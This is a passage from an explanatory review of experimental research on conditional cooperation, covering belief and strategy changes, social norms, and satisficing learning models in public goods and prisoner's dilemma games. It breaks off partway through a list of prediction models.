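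To keep the task manageable, they used a sequential prisoner's dilemma like Eichenseer and Moser's, but with three choices instead of two. Each player has 100 tokens and can send 0, 50 or 100 of them to the other, who receives three times that amount. Both end with 300 if they send everything, and with 100 if they send nothing. The second mover always earns the most by sending nothing. Each student decided what to send as first mover and how to respond as second mover to each of the three possible amounts. A random draw then determined who moved first. The students played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, after passing a quiz and playing four practice rounds against computers.

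A free rider is a second mover who sends nothing in all three cases. A conditional cooperator is one whose transfer rises at least once, and never falls, as the first mover sends more. In half of the sessions, first movers also saw their partner's responses to all three cases after each round. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2019) gave the shares for each round in an earlier working paper, also called *The Stability of Conditional Cooperation*.

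| | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, partner's responses hidden | 68% | 32% |
| Conditional cooperators, partner's responses shown | 62% | 36% |
| Free riders, partner's responses hidden | 24% | 62% |
| Free riders, partner's responses shown | 29% | 56% |

A first mover who sent everything had about a two-in-three chance of meeting a conditional cooperator in the first round and about a one-in-three chance in the last. If schedules are fixed, falling beliefs cannot cause this change, because a schedule already includes a response to every amount the first mover might send.

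The perfect matchers, who were best able to sustain cooperation, changed strategy the most. Andreozzi and colleagues called a student stable if their first-round strategy was also their most common one in the last five rounds. Of the 35 initial free riders, 27 were stable, compared with only 16 of the 54 perfect matchers. Many perfect matchers became free riders, but the reverse was rare.

Students who expected others to reward a full transfer were more likely to be conditional cooperators themselves. The estimates imply that the odds of stating a conditionally cooperative strategy fell by about 21 per cent per round, and still fell by about 16 per cent per round after Andreozzi and colleagues controlled for beliefs. By the later rounds, the students had become more selfish than they thought the others were.

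Andreozzi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that people reciprocate other players' strategies as well as their actions. A student who learns that many partners would not return a favour may stop returning favours too, even to a partner who has just been generous. This fits earlier experiments that grouped non-selfish players together, in which cooperation stayed high throughout. (Those experiments also count somewhat against the view that imperfect matching will reduce cooperation over time even without free riders.) But if students were reacting to their partners' strategies, those who could see the strategies should have changed faster, and they did not.

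For this reason, Andreozzi and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that students were learning that reciprocating cost them money, which is close to the rival account of Burton-Chellew and West. The experiment also cannot rule out the remaining explanation, that some students cooperated early to encourage cooperation from people they might meet again, and stopped as the end approached.

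### How much each account explains

In Zurich, beliefs and a single schedule for each student accounted for about nine tenths of the downward trend in contributions. In Trento, beliefs accounted for less than a third of the trend away from conditionally cooperative strategies. The first figure concerns the amounts people gave and the second concerns the schedules themselves, so they are not shares of the same decline. But they lead to different expectations about how ten rounds of experience will affect a schedule.

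Fischbacher and Gächter had some students in Zurich fill in the table at the start of the session and others at the end. Of about 70 students in each group, 14 entered only zeros when the table came first and 18 when it came last, a difference that was not statistically significant. If experience had changed the Zurich students as much as it changed those in Trento, about 40 of the students who filled in the table last should have been free riders.

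Andreozzi and colleagues suspect that students think harder about their strategies when they have to restate them after seeing each result. If so, the repeated questions may have caused some of the recorded change. The games also differed, and a two-player game with three choices may make it easier to see that returning a favour costs money. In the Zurich study, students reported their beliefs and chose their contributions in the same rounds. Someone who had decided to give less for another reason might also have come to expect less from others, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the lower contribution to beliefs.

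Other studies suggest that the share of each type can stay stable even when many individuals change type. Andreozzi and colleagues point to an experiment by Muller and colleagues, who asked participants for their contribution schedules in each of five rounds. The shares hardly changed, but almost two thirds of participants changed type at least once. Volk and colleagues questioned people three times over five months and found much the same, with nearly half changing type at least once.

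Imperfect matching is therefore enough to make contributions fall, and it explains most of the decline in Zurich. The Trento results show that willingness to reciprocate can also fall, but not how much this adds to the decline in an ordinary public goods game, where players do not restate their schedules.

### What happens after a restart

In an experiment by Andreoni in 1988, contributions rose again after a fresh start, which suggests that players had not given less only because they had learned for good that keeping their money earns them more. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone who took out loans in groups, typically of five. Unless a group repaid its loan in full, all of its members lost access to further credit. Unlike in the standard public goods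 game, a member can gain by paying if that payment decides whether the group reaches the full amount. But each member still benefits if the others pay more than their share.

Over five years, the groups' repayments fell during each loan and recovered when the next one began. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the monthly instalment paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.24 points when the new loan began. The members and rules were largely the same, but the lender's staff had reminded everyone of their joint responsibility.

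In interviews, borrowers spoke of becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues conclude that motivation and effort had faded, and argue that learning, strategy or a lack of money was not the cause. The lender recorded payments only by group, so the records don't show whether members came to expect less of one another or became less willing to do their part. Repayments recovered only temporarily after each restart, and fell faster with every new loan.

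## How social norms shape contributions

The lender's reminders of joint responsibility in Sierra Leone could have raised repayments because borrowers now expected one another to pay, or because they felt they ought to pay. A rising contribution schedule is similarly ambiguous, since someone who gives more when others do may be following a social norm or acting on a personal preference.

### Three reasons to match others

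Suppose a player expects the other three members of a group to give 10 tokens each, and so gives 10 too. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The player follows a descriptive norm, which is what people in the group do or seem to do. Giving 10 is simply the usual thing.
- The player follows an injunctive norm, which is what people in the group seem to approve of. Giving less would feel wrong or attract disapproval.
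- The player has a preference about how people treat one another or what they earn, such as a wish to repay kindness (reciprocity) or a dislike of earning more or less than others. This player would match the others even if nobody had any opinion about what people ought to give.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri combines the first two in a widely used definition, which Kölle and Quercia (2021) adopt in *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most people in their reference network follow it, and that most of those people think one ought to follow it. A person's reference network is the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to that person. Bicchieri calls the belief about what others do an empirical expectation, and the belief about what others think one should do a normative expectation.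 Someone who would give 10 tokens whatever others did or thought is not following a social norm in this sense.

The two kinds of norm are hard to separate in practice. Te Velde and Louis point out in *How do Descriptive Norms Influence Behaviour?* that what people do is evidence of what they approve of, what cooperation costs and how likely sanctions are. The line between norms and preferences is also disputed. Some researchers treat reciprocity as a norm, while FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, prefer to see it as a mechanism that leads people to follow norms such as fairness and cooperation.

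### A norm that weakens as people break it

A norm can produce conditional cooperators who have no wish to repay kindness or to equalise earnings. Spichtig and Traxler (2007), in *Social Norms and the Evolution of Conditional Cooperation*, show this with a model of a large population in which each person either contributes or does not. Let xᵢ be 1 if person i contributes and 0 if not, and let p be the share of people who contribute. Then

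utility of person i = −c × xᵢ − θᵢ × s(p) × (1 − xᵢ) + benefit from the public good

Here c is the cost of contributing, and s(p) is the sanction for not contributing, which may be guilt or other people's disapproval. The sanction is zero when nobody contributes and grows with the share of people who do. θᵢ is the person's norm sensitivity, or how much the sanction bothers them.

The population is so large that one person's choice makes no noticeable difference to the public good. A person therefore contributes only if the sanction would bother them more than the cost:

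θᵢ × s(p) > c

Someone who doesn't care about the norm never contributes. Someone moderately sensitive to it contributes when most others do, but stops when too few do, because the sanction no longer outweighs the cost.

For example, let the cost be 1 and the sanction 2p. Suppose that 20 per cent of people have a sensitivity of 0, 40 per cent a sensitivity of 0.8 and 40 per cent a sensitivity of 2. If everyone responds to the share who contributed last time, the following happens.

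| Share who contributed last time | Sanction | Who contributes now | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | Both sensitive groups | 80% |
| 80% | 1.6 | Both sensitive groups | 80% |
| 60% | 1.2 | Only the most sensitive group | 40% |
| 40% | 0.8 | Only the most sensitive group | 40% |
| 20% | 0.4 | Nobody | 0% |

The same people can thus settle at 80 per cent, 40 per cent or zero, depending on where they start. If an accident reduces contributions from 80 to 60 per cent, they will fall further to 40 rather than recover. Spichtig and Traxler prove that an equilibrium with no contributions always exists in their model. Equilibria with contributions exist only if enough people are sufficiently sensitive to the norm.

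Because of these multiple equilibria, a small change in the norm can have a large effect on contributions, but only in some populations. Tessone, Sánchez and Schweitzer (2012), in *Diversity-induced resonance in the response to social norms*, simulated a version of the model in which the sanction alternately strengthened and weakened by 5 per cent. When people were almost equally sensitive to the norm, contributions hardly changed. When their sensitivities differed moderately, the same variation could switch the population between mostly contributing and mostly not contributing. Very large differences removed the effect. A campaign to strengthen a norm might therefore succeed in one community and fail in another with the same average sensitivity. Where it succeeds, a slight weakening of the norm could reverse the gains.

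### How norm sensitivity evolves

Spichtig and Traxler then let norm sensitivity change as people come to resemble those with the highest social status. Contributors lose status equal to the cost of contributing, and non-contributors lose status equal to the sanction. Non-contributors lose this full amount even if they do not mind the sanction, because others may still shun them.

If society always stays near one equilibrium, the norm either strengthens or disappears. In the example, when 80 per cent contribute, the sanction of 1.6 exceeds the cost of 1, so contributors have higher status and norm sensitivity spreads. When 40 per cent contribute, the sanction is only 0.8, so non-contributors have higher status and sensitivity falls until nobody contributes. The sanction equals the cost when exactly half contribute, but any small departure from this balance grows. Spichtig and Traxler found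 no stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors under these conditions.

The outcome is different if people sometimes face a strong norm and sometimes a weak one. If they spend half their time facing each, their loss of status is as follows.

| Norm sensitivity | Behaviour | Loss when 80% contribute | Loss when 40% contribute | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never contributes | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
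| 0.8 | Contributes only when 80% do | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Contributes in both situations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the sanction for not contributing is larger than the cost of contributing in one situation and smaller in the other, conditional cooperators lose the least because they contribute only in the first. This holds however people divide their time between the two situations.

The result depends on what counts as success. If people copied those who earned the most money, never contributing would win in both situations, and norm sensitivity would always decline. Spichtig and Traxler also take the sanctions as given and do not explain why anyone would bother to impose them. Their main method keeps the spread of sensitivities constant from one generation to the next, which keeps all three kinds of people in the population. Under the standard rule, by which successful types become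 more common, only conditional cooperators would remain, although experiments consistently find free riders as well.

### What people think one ought to give

To test whether a norm of conditional cooperation exists, researchers need to know what people think one ought to do, not only what they do. Most use a method that the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published in 2013. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a six-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating among all participants. This gives them a reason to report what they think others consider appropriate instead of their own opinion.

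Kölle and Quercia used this method with 179 people who did not play the game. These spectators rated contributions in a four-player game with 20 tokens per player and an MPCR of 0.5. Some rated contributions that a player makes without knowing what the others gave, and the rest rated contributions made in response to a known average. The ratings below run from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

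| Average contribution of the others | Giving 0 | Giving 10 | Giving 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | −0.79 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.28 | −0.54 |
| 10 | −0.83 | 0.89 | −0.42 |
| 20 | −0.91 | −0.57 | 0.91 |

When the spectators knew what the others gave, they considered matching it exactly the most appropriate response at every level, including zero. They disapproved of giving less than the others and, about half as strongly per token, of giving more. Kölle and Quercia suggest that people may think players should avoid being exploited, or may resent someone whose generosity makes others look bad.

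The spectators also earned money for guessing what players did. For known contributions, 62 per cent of their guesses were exact matches, so their expectations were close to what they thought appropriate. For unknown contributions, they thought a player should give everything but expected an average of only 10.3 tokens. A separate group of 64 students who played this game gave 9.6 on average.

Kölle and Quercia then tried to predict the students' choices from the money each choice would earn and its appropriateness rating. When the students knew what the others gave, the ratings greatly improved the predictions. The estimates imply that one point on the rating scale mattered as much as about 6.7 tokens of earnings. If the others give 20 tokens, giving 20 instead of nothing costs a player 10 tokens but raises the rating by 1.82 points, which is worth about 12 tokens. If the others give 10,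 matching them costs only 5 tokens, and the better rating is worth about 11.5. The net benefit of matching is therefore much smaller when others give a lot, which may help explain why many conditional cooperators match only partly.

When others' contributions were unknown, the ratings did not predict how much students contributed. Kölle and Quercia conclude, in line with Bicchieri's definition, that people follow an injunctive norm only if they expect enough others to follow it. This is plausible, but each student made only one decision of this kind, so an effect would have been harder to detect. A dislike of unequal payoffs would also lead players to match known contributions, whatever the spectators approved of. And since the spectators earned money by agreeing with one another, some may have chosen matching because it was the most obvious answer. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator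 Games* objects more generally that experiments of this kind relate beliefs about norms to behaviour, and that calling this measuring a norm would be an overstatement.

Matching is also an obvious rule only if the players are alike. When they differ, people may disagree about what is fair. In a survey for Reuben and Riedl's *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, uninvolved people had clear views on fair contributions, but these conflicted because some favoured efficiency and others equality or equity. Views about fairness were not enough to sustain contributions in the accompanying experiment, where all groups without punishment moved towards free riding, including those whose members were alike.

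### Following others when it makes no difference to them

One way to separate norms from preferences is to remove the reasons for reciprocity. In *Conformity to descriptive norms* (2022), te Velde and Louis varied participants' beliefs about how many others contributed and, independently, how the number of contributors affected the benefit of contributing. They also varied whether contributions went to a public good or to an outside recipient. Participants might have followed others because they liked to conform, wanted to do their part when others did theirs, or took others' behaviour as a sign that contributing was useful. The wish to conform was the strongest motive. Participants followed the majority even when its behaviour implied that their own contribution mattered relatively little.

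Katuščák and Miklánek, by contrast, attributed only a tenth of the average response in the contribution table to conformity, but their participants could conform only to the choices of three outsiders. People may find a custom more compelling when many others follow it. The share due to conformity probably depends on how the experimenter presents others' behaviour.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied rule-following in a task with no other players. Their online experiments had 14,034 participants. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. They read that the rule was to wait for the green light, but also that they would earn the most by taking the fastest route to the finish. Waiting cost about half of the possible earnings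 and helped nobody, yet 66 per cent of participants waited. Among those who first answered questions about how waiting would affect their earnings, 58 per cent waited.

Gächter and colleagues then measured the effects of the two kinds of norm separately. Some participants stated whether they would wait at each of five levels of compliance by other people, and different participants did the same for five levels of disapproval.

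| What participants responded to | Waited at the lowest level (0–20% of others) | Waited at the highest level (81–100% of others) |
|---|---|---|
| How many others wait | 28.5% | 56% |
| How many others disapprove of not waiting | 35.2% | 56% |

Both kinds of norm influenced behaviour, even though no participant could repay a kindness or reduce an inequality by waiting. About a fifth of participants would wait in all five cases. Gächter and colleagues interpret this as respect for the rule itself.

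Bad examples had more influence than good ones. In a version where participants watched up to six earlier players, seeing all of them wait hardly increased compliance, while seeing one of several ignore the light reduced it by about eight percentage points. In another experiment, seeing others break the rule made breaking it seem less inappropriate. This supports Spichtig and Traxler's assumption that sanctions weaken as more people break a norm.

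Concern for others made a smaller difference. Compliance rose from 55 to 61 per cent when ignoring the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. The traffic light experiments show that people will follow norms without any concern for others' payoffs, but they cannot show how much of the giving in a public goods game has this cause, because the experimenter announced a rule, whereas the instructions for a public goods game do not say how much anyone should give. However, participants who waited at the light were also more likely to be conditional cooperators in a social dilemma.

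### The spread of contributions

The usual contribution table gives only the average of the others' contributions. An average of 10 tokens could mean that all three gave 10, or that one gave 19, another 11 and the last nothing. These two cases suggest very different norms.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, asked 120 people in China how much they would give in response to three sets of contributions with the same average. The participants also guessed the average response of all participants to each set and rated how appropriate different responses were. Each participant had 20 tokens, and the MPCR was 0.5.

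| Contributions of the other three | 10, 10, 10 | 5, 8, 17 | 0, 11, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in response | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Average guess about participants' responses | 7.2 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Appropriateness of giving 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Appropriateness of giving 0 | −0.43 | −0.42 | 0.02 |

Contributions were about a third lower when the others' contributions differed the most. Participants rated 10 tokens, the average, as the most appropriate amount in all three cases. But the norm became weaker, as the gap in ratings between giving 10 tokens and giving nothing shrank from 1.13 points to 0.37.

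The lowest contribution also fell from 10 to 5 to 0 as the spread increased, so participants may have been reacting to the least generous member rather than to the spread itself. A strong dislike of earning less than others could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues note that players in Fehr and Schmidt's well-known model of this dislike never give more than the lowest contributor. That prediction was too strict, because participants who gave anything still gave 5.8 tokens on average when the lowest contribution was zero.

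In that experiment, participants knew exactly what each of the others gave. In *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose and Polarized Norms*, Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people know only how contributions are distributed. They recruited 1,203 Americans for a two-person game with 4 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.7. Each participant saw one of six distributions and knew that the partner's contribution would come from it. The distributions had an average of either 1.6 or 2.4 tokens, with contributions that were close together (a tight norm), spread out (a loose norm) or mostly at the two extremes (a polarized norm).

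Whether the spread should matter depends on how much people mind a mismatch with their partner. If the discomfort grows with the square of the difference, large mismatches are especially unpleasant, and people should aim near the average whatever the spread. If it grows in proportion to the difference, the whole distribution matters. Let α be the discomfort for each token a person gives above the partner's contribution, and β the discomfort for each token below it. Giving one more token costs 0.3 in money, adds α if the partner has given no more than the person already has, and saves β if the partner has given more. Leaving aside people's views about what is right, a person should keep adding tokens as long as

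share of partners who have given no more < (β − 0.3) / (α + β)

Suppose that 40 per cent of partners give nothing and 60 per cent give all 4 tokens. For someone with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.5. The share on the left stays at 0.4 until the person has given everything, so they give all 4 tokens. For someone with α = 0.7 and β = 0.8, the right-hand side is a third, so they give nothing. Neither gives an intermediate amount, although doing so would rule out the largest mismatches.

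Participants behaved much as this second account predicts. The variance of their own contributions was 1.26 under tight norms, 1.65 under loose norms and 2.68 under polarized norms. Many who faced a polarized norm gave the maximum and accepted the risk that their partner would give nothing. Participants' views about what one should do, and their dislike of giving more or less than a partner, also mattered more under loose and polarized norms. An average alone is therefore a poor summary of a descriptive norm, because two groups with the same average contribution can lead newcomers to behave quite differently.

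### Where "norm" adds to "belief about others"

"Descriptive norm" is often just another name for a belief. If researchers measure the norm as the average contribution a player expects from others, a weakening norm is the same as falling expectations, which Fischbacher and Gächter had already studied. Groups settling at different levels of cooperation does not show that they follow a norm either. Kölle and Quercia point out that the public goods game also has several equilibria when players care about reciprocity or equal payoffs.

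A norm is a separate explanation when it predicts something that beliefs about contributions and preferences about payoffs do not. For example, a norm predicts that people will conform even when this helps nobody, as they did at the traffic light, and that they will disapprove of unusual generosity in others. Players who dislike inequality would avoid giving more than the rest, but they would have no particular reason to think it inappropriate when someone else does.

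An injunctive norm should also affect contributions separately from what others are likely to do, but the evidence for this from the public goods game is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested whether changes in the appropriateness ratings could explain why people gave less when contributions were more spread out. They estimated that the ratings accounted for 5 per cent of this reduction, and expectations about others' responses for 19 per cent. Neither estimate was statistically different from zero, but both were very imprecise because the study had only 120 participants. The ratings could plausibly account for up to about a third of the reduction.

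Kölle and Quercia varied what the other players contributed, as did Wang and colleagues, and both studies found that the ratings changed too. A more direct test would change what participants believe others approve of while keeping the others' contributions the same. The traffic light experiment came closer by varying only the level of disapproval. However, participants who heard that most people disapproved of ignoring the light may also have assumed that most people waited.

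## How satisficing can produce conditional cooperation

Players who follow a norm, repay kindness or dislike unequal payoffs have to consider the other members of the group. But players who repeat whatever has earned them enough, without looking at what the others did, could also give more when others give more. Simulated players of this kind can look just like conditional cooperators. It is harder to establish whether real players learn this way.

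### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts and can calculate which action will bring the best result. He gave the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers usually arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next, so it is reasonable to take the first offer that is good enough. If all the offers arrived together, the seller would take the highest. Simon soon named the practice of accepting a good enough option satisficing. Psychologists call the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results the aspiration level.

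A player in a repeated public goods game gets one result at a time. Someone who understands the rules can work out that a smaller contribution would have earned more, but a satisficing player doesn't do this calculation. The satisficing player carries on as before if the payoff is above the aspiration level and tries something else if it is below.

### The Bush-Mosteller rule

In 1955, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a simple mathematical rule for learning from rewards. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, adapted it to the public goods game. Their groups had four players with one unit of money each and a multiplier of 1.6, so the MPCR was 0.4, as in Zurich. If a player contributes a and the other three contribute m on average, then

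payoff = 1 − 0.6a + 1.2m

Each simulated player has an expected contribution, p, between 0 and 1. The actual contribution varies randomly around p with a standard deviation of 0.2. After each round, the player compares the payoff with the aspiration level A, and the result is the stimulus

s = tanh[β(payoff − A)]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, hardly changes small numbers but keeps large ones between −1 and 1. The stimulus is positive when the player is satisfied and negative when dissatisfied. β is the player's sensitivity to the difference between the payoff and the aspiration level.

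The player also needs to know which behaviour to repeat or avoid. Ezaki and colleagues therefore set a threshold, X, and treated contributions of X or more as cooperation and smaller ones as defection. The new expected contribution depends on which of four cases applies.

| What the player gave | Satisfied (s is zero or more) | Dissatisfied (s is negative) |
|---|---|---|
| X or more | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
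| Less than X | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

A satisfied player raises their expected contribution after a large contribution and lowers it after a small one. A dissatisfied player does the reverse. The factors p and 1 − p keep the expected contribution between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose A is 0.9, β is 0.4 and X is 0.4. A player with an expected contribution of 0.6 gives that amount, and the others also average 0.6. The payoff is 1 − 0.36 + 0.72 = 1.36, 0.46 above the aspiration level. The stimulus is tanh(0.184), or about 0.18, and the new expected contribution is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.18, or about 0.67. If the others had averaged only 0.1, the payoff would have been 0.76 and the player would have been dissatisfied. The table also includes a player who gave little.

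| Expected contribution | Actual contribution | Others' average | Payoff | Stimulus | New expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.76 | −0.06 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.66 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The player who gave 0.6 behaves like a conditional cooperator and will give more after a round in which the others were generous. The player who gave 0.1 is satisfied in both cases and will give even less. Generous partners make this drop larger, because they make the small contribution more rewarding.

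How much a player needs from the others depends on how much the player gave. With these settings, someone who gives 0.6 is satisfied if the others average at least 0.22, while someone who gives everything needs an average of about 0.42. A player who gives no more than a sixth of the endowment is satisfied even if nobody else gives anything. (In a larger group with the same MPCR, the others can add more to the payoff, so the same aspiration is easier to meet.)

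### Moody conditional cooperation

The difference between the two players in the example resembles a pattern already found in several experiments, in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with a number of neighbours at once and had to choose the same action towards all of them. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated too, while people who had just defected took little notice of their neighbours. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation, because a player's response to others depends on the player's "mood", as shown by their own last action.

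Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, describe it with two formulas, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round:

- after cooperating, the probability of cooperating again is px + r
- after defecting, the probability of cooperating is q, whatever x is

Here p is a slope, not the expected contribution. Cimini and Sánchez count at least five independent experiments with this pattern, including one with people aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona.

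In the worked example, the player who gave 0.6 gives about 0.11 more after a round with generous partners than after one with ungenerous partners, while the player who gave 0.1 gives about 0.05 less. In a population with equal numbers of both, the average contribution would still be slightly higher after a round with generous partners, at 0.41 compared with 0.38. An observer who ignored the players' own previous contributions would therefore see ordinary conditional cooperation.

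### What the simulations produced

Ezaki and colleagues simulated 25,000 groups playing 25 rounds each. At the settings in the example, average contributions rose with what the other members had given in the previous round, and the moody pattern appeared when the researchers separated high from low contributors. Both patterns were also clear with a threshold of 0.3, but conditional cooperation was weak with a threshold of 0.5. Across the combinations they tried, the patterns were robust if β was above about 0.2, the aspiration level was no higher than 1 and the threshold was between 0.1 and 0.4. Players with a much lower β hardly react to their payoffs, so what others contribute has little effect on what they do.

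The limit of 1 on the aspiration level is the payoff a player gets if nobody contributes. The following table shows why this limit matters, assuming for simplicity that players give either everything or nothing.

| Outcome | Payoff | Aspiration 0.3 | Aspiration 0.9 | Aspiration 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player alone contributes | 0.4 | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied |
| Nobody contributes | 1.0 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
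| Everybody contributes | 1.6 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Everybody except the player contributes | 2.2 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

With an aspiration level of 0.9, players keep contributing while others do, stop once they find themselves contributing alone, and are then satisfied with giving nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever is called GRIM. Ezaki and colleagues describe their learners as a noisy version of GRIM, because the learners change gradually and sometimes depart from the pattern by chance. In the public goods game, for example, a player with an expected contribution of 0.1 will still give 0.4 or more in about one round in ten.

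With an aspiration level of 1.3, players are unhappy when nobody contributes, so they start contributing again. This resembles the Pavlov strategy, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which does well in the two-person prisoner's dilemma. But it does not produce conditional cooperation here. At this aspiration level, the low contributor from the worked example would raise their contribution from 0.2 to 0.28 after a round in which the others averaged 0.1, and lower it to 0.17 if the others averaged 0.6. Low contributors would give more when others had given less, which human players don't do.

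The simulations of the prisoner's dilemma gave similar results. Cooperation fell for about 20 rounds and then levelled off, roughly as it does in experiments. The patterns held whether players had neighbours on a grid, belonged to a random network or all played with one another, and even when up to half of the players always defected. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people's aspirations may have evolved to protect them from such players. A permanent defector can exploit a Pavlov player every other round, but cannot keep exploiting a GRIM player. The moody pattern did not appear when the researchers simulated noisy GRIM players who followed the strategy directly without learning, so gradual learning seems necessary for it, at least in this family of models.

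Cimini and Sánchez had reached a different conclusion about aspirations. They gave their simulated players the moody rule from the start and let its parameters, p, r and q, change with experience. They tested several learning rules, including copying successful neighbours and choosing the best reply. Only aspiration-based learning led to stable values similar to those in the experiments, with about 30 per cent cooperation. This happened when the aspiration level lay between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. When the aspiration level was below the payoff for mutual defection, cooperation died out in a well-mixed population, but they called such a low aspiration "at least questionable".

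Ezaki and colleagues object that this model was almost bound to produce moody players, since the rule was built in. Their own model is more informative about where the pattern could come from, because it has no rule that makes players respond to others. Its low aspiration level is also more plausible in the public goods game than it sounds. At a level of 0.9, a player is satisfied unless a round costs more than a tenth of the endowment. Many people might treat a loss of that size as a reason to change course, even if they never considered what the group could achieve.

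### Responding to others without seeing them

The learners in this model know only what they contributed and what they earned. They never see other people's contributions, which affect them only by raising their payoffs. Because they have no beliefs about what others do or approve of, the model contains neither descriptive nor injunctive norms. The learners also have no wish to repay kindness, and they could not tell whether a high payoff came from a generous partner or from chance.

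This makes it harder to interpret conditional cooperation in repeated games. Keser and van Winden's players tended to move towards the others' average from the previous round. Satisficing players who had given more than the others, and earned too little, would have moved the same way. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) distinguishes "hard" conditional cooperators, who follow a fixed rule for responding to other people's behaviour, from "soft" ones, whose conditional behaviour comes from learning to increase their rewards.

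Satisficing cannot explain how people fill in a contribution table before they have earned anything. A Bush-Mosteller learner has only one expected contribution at that point and would give the same answer in every row. The model would need an addition, such as habits from outside the laboratory, to account for the rising schedules in Zurich. It does not explain first-round contributions either, because the researchers have to choose the players' starting points.

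Although the model contains no norms, it can still be used to study how a satisficing group might acquire a stable custom. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) places a learning agent among satisficing agents for a related purpose.

### Aspirations that depend on other people's earnings

Aspiration levels need not be fixed. People may want more as they get used to earning more, or may judge their earnings by what others earn. These variants can lead to very different results.

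In the simplest adaptive version, the aspiration level moves part of the way towards each new payoff. When Cimini and Sánchez also tried this, their players' aspirations settled between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and about 20 per cent of choices were cooperative. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) uses a version of the Bush-Mosteller rule that lets two players learn to cooperate under a wide range of conditions.

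A social aspiration depends on other people's payoffs. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) models a large population whose members meet new partners in every period and share one aspiration level, which follows a population-wide statistic such as the average payoff. Players who earn less than this level switch actions, and they switch more often the further they fall short. In 2000, the economist Huw Dixon applied a similar idea to competing firms. Firms that change their strategy whenever they earn less than the average for the whole economy can end up colluding without intending to.

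Comparing oneself with others can help cooperation, but the result depends on whom people compare themselves with. A free rider always earns more than the other members of the same group. If three members of a group contribute and earn 1.2 each, while a free rider earns 2.2, the group's average payoff is 1.45. If this average is the aspiration level, the three contributors are dissatisfied and the free rider is satisfied, so contributions will fall.

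Now suppose there are two groups. Everyone in one group contributes and earns 1.6, while nobody in the other contributes and they all earn 1. The average across both groups is 1.3, so the contributors are satisfied, but the others are dissatisfied and will try something else. An aspiration based on the wider population can therefore make the members of a group dissatisfied when none of them contributes, which a comparison within the group can never do.

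In both versions, players depend on other people in a way that Ezaki and colleagues' learners do not. But a player who wants to earn as much as others may have no view about how much anyone should contribute. This aspiration is closer to a dislike of falling behind than to a social norm.

### The learning rule fitted to people

To test whether people learn this way, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, had 200 students at Hokkaido University in Japan play in groups of four. Half stayed in the same group and half got new partners every round. Everyone played 20 rounds of a public goods game with an endowment of 25 yen (about 20 US cents) and a multiplier of 1.6, without being told in advance how long it would last. They also played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with all three partners at once. Before each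 round, they saw what the members of their current group had done and earned in the previous one.

In the public goods game, contributions fell whether group membership was fixed or reshuffled, but they were higher when it was fixed. Students gave more if the others had given more in the previous round, with a correlation of 0.55 under fixed membership and 0.21 under reshuffled membership. Students who had given more than half of their endowment also tended to give more in the next round than those who had given less.

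But low contributors also gave more when others had given more, with a correlation of 0.33 under fixed membership, compared with 0.42 for high contributors. A student's own previous contribution mainly changed the general level of giving. This differs from the moody pattern of the earlier experiments and from the worked example, in which the low contributor gives less after others have been generous.

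Horita and colleagues then compared four ways of predicting a student's next choice:

- Plain conditional cooperation uses only what the others did in the previous round.
- The moody rule also uses what the student did, and allows the response to others to depend on it.
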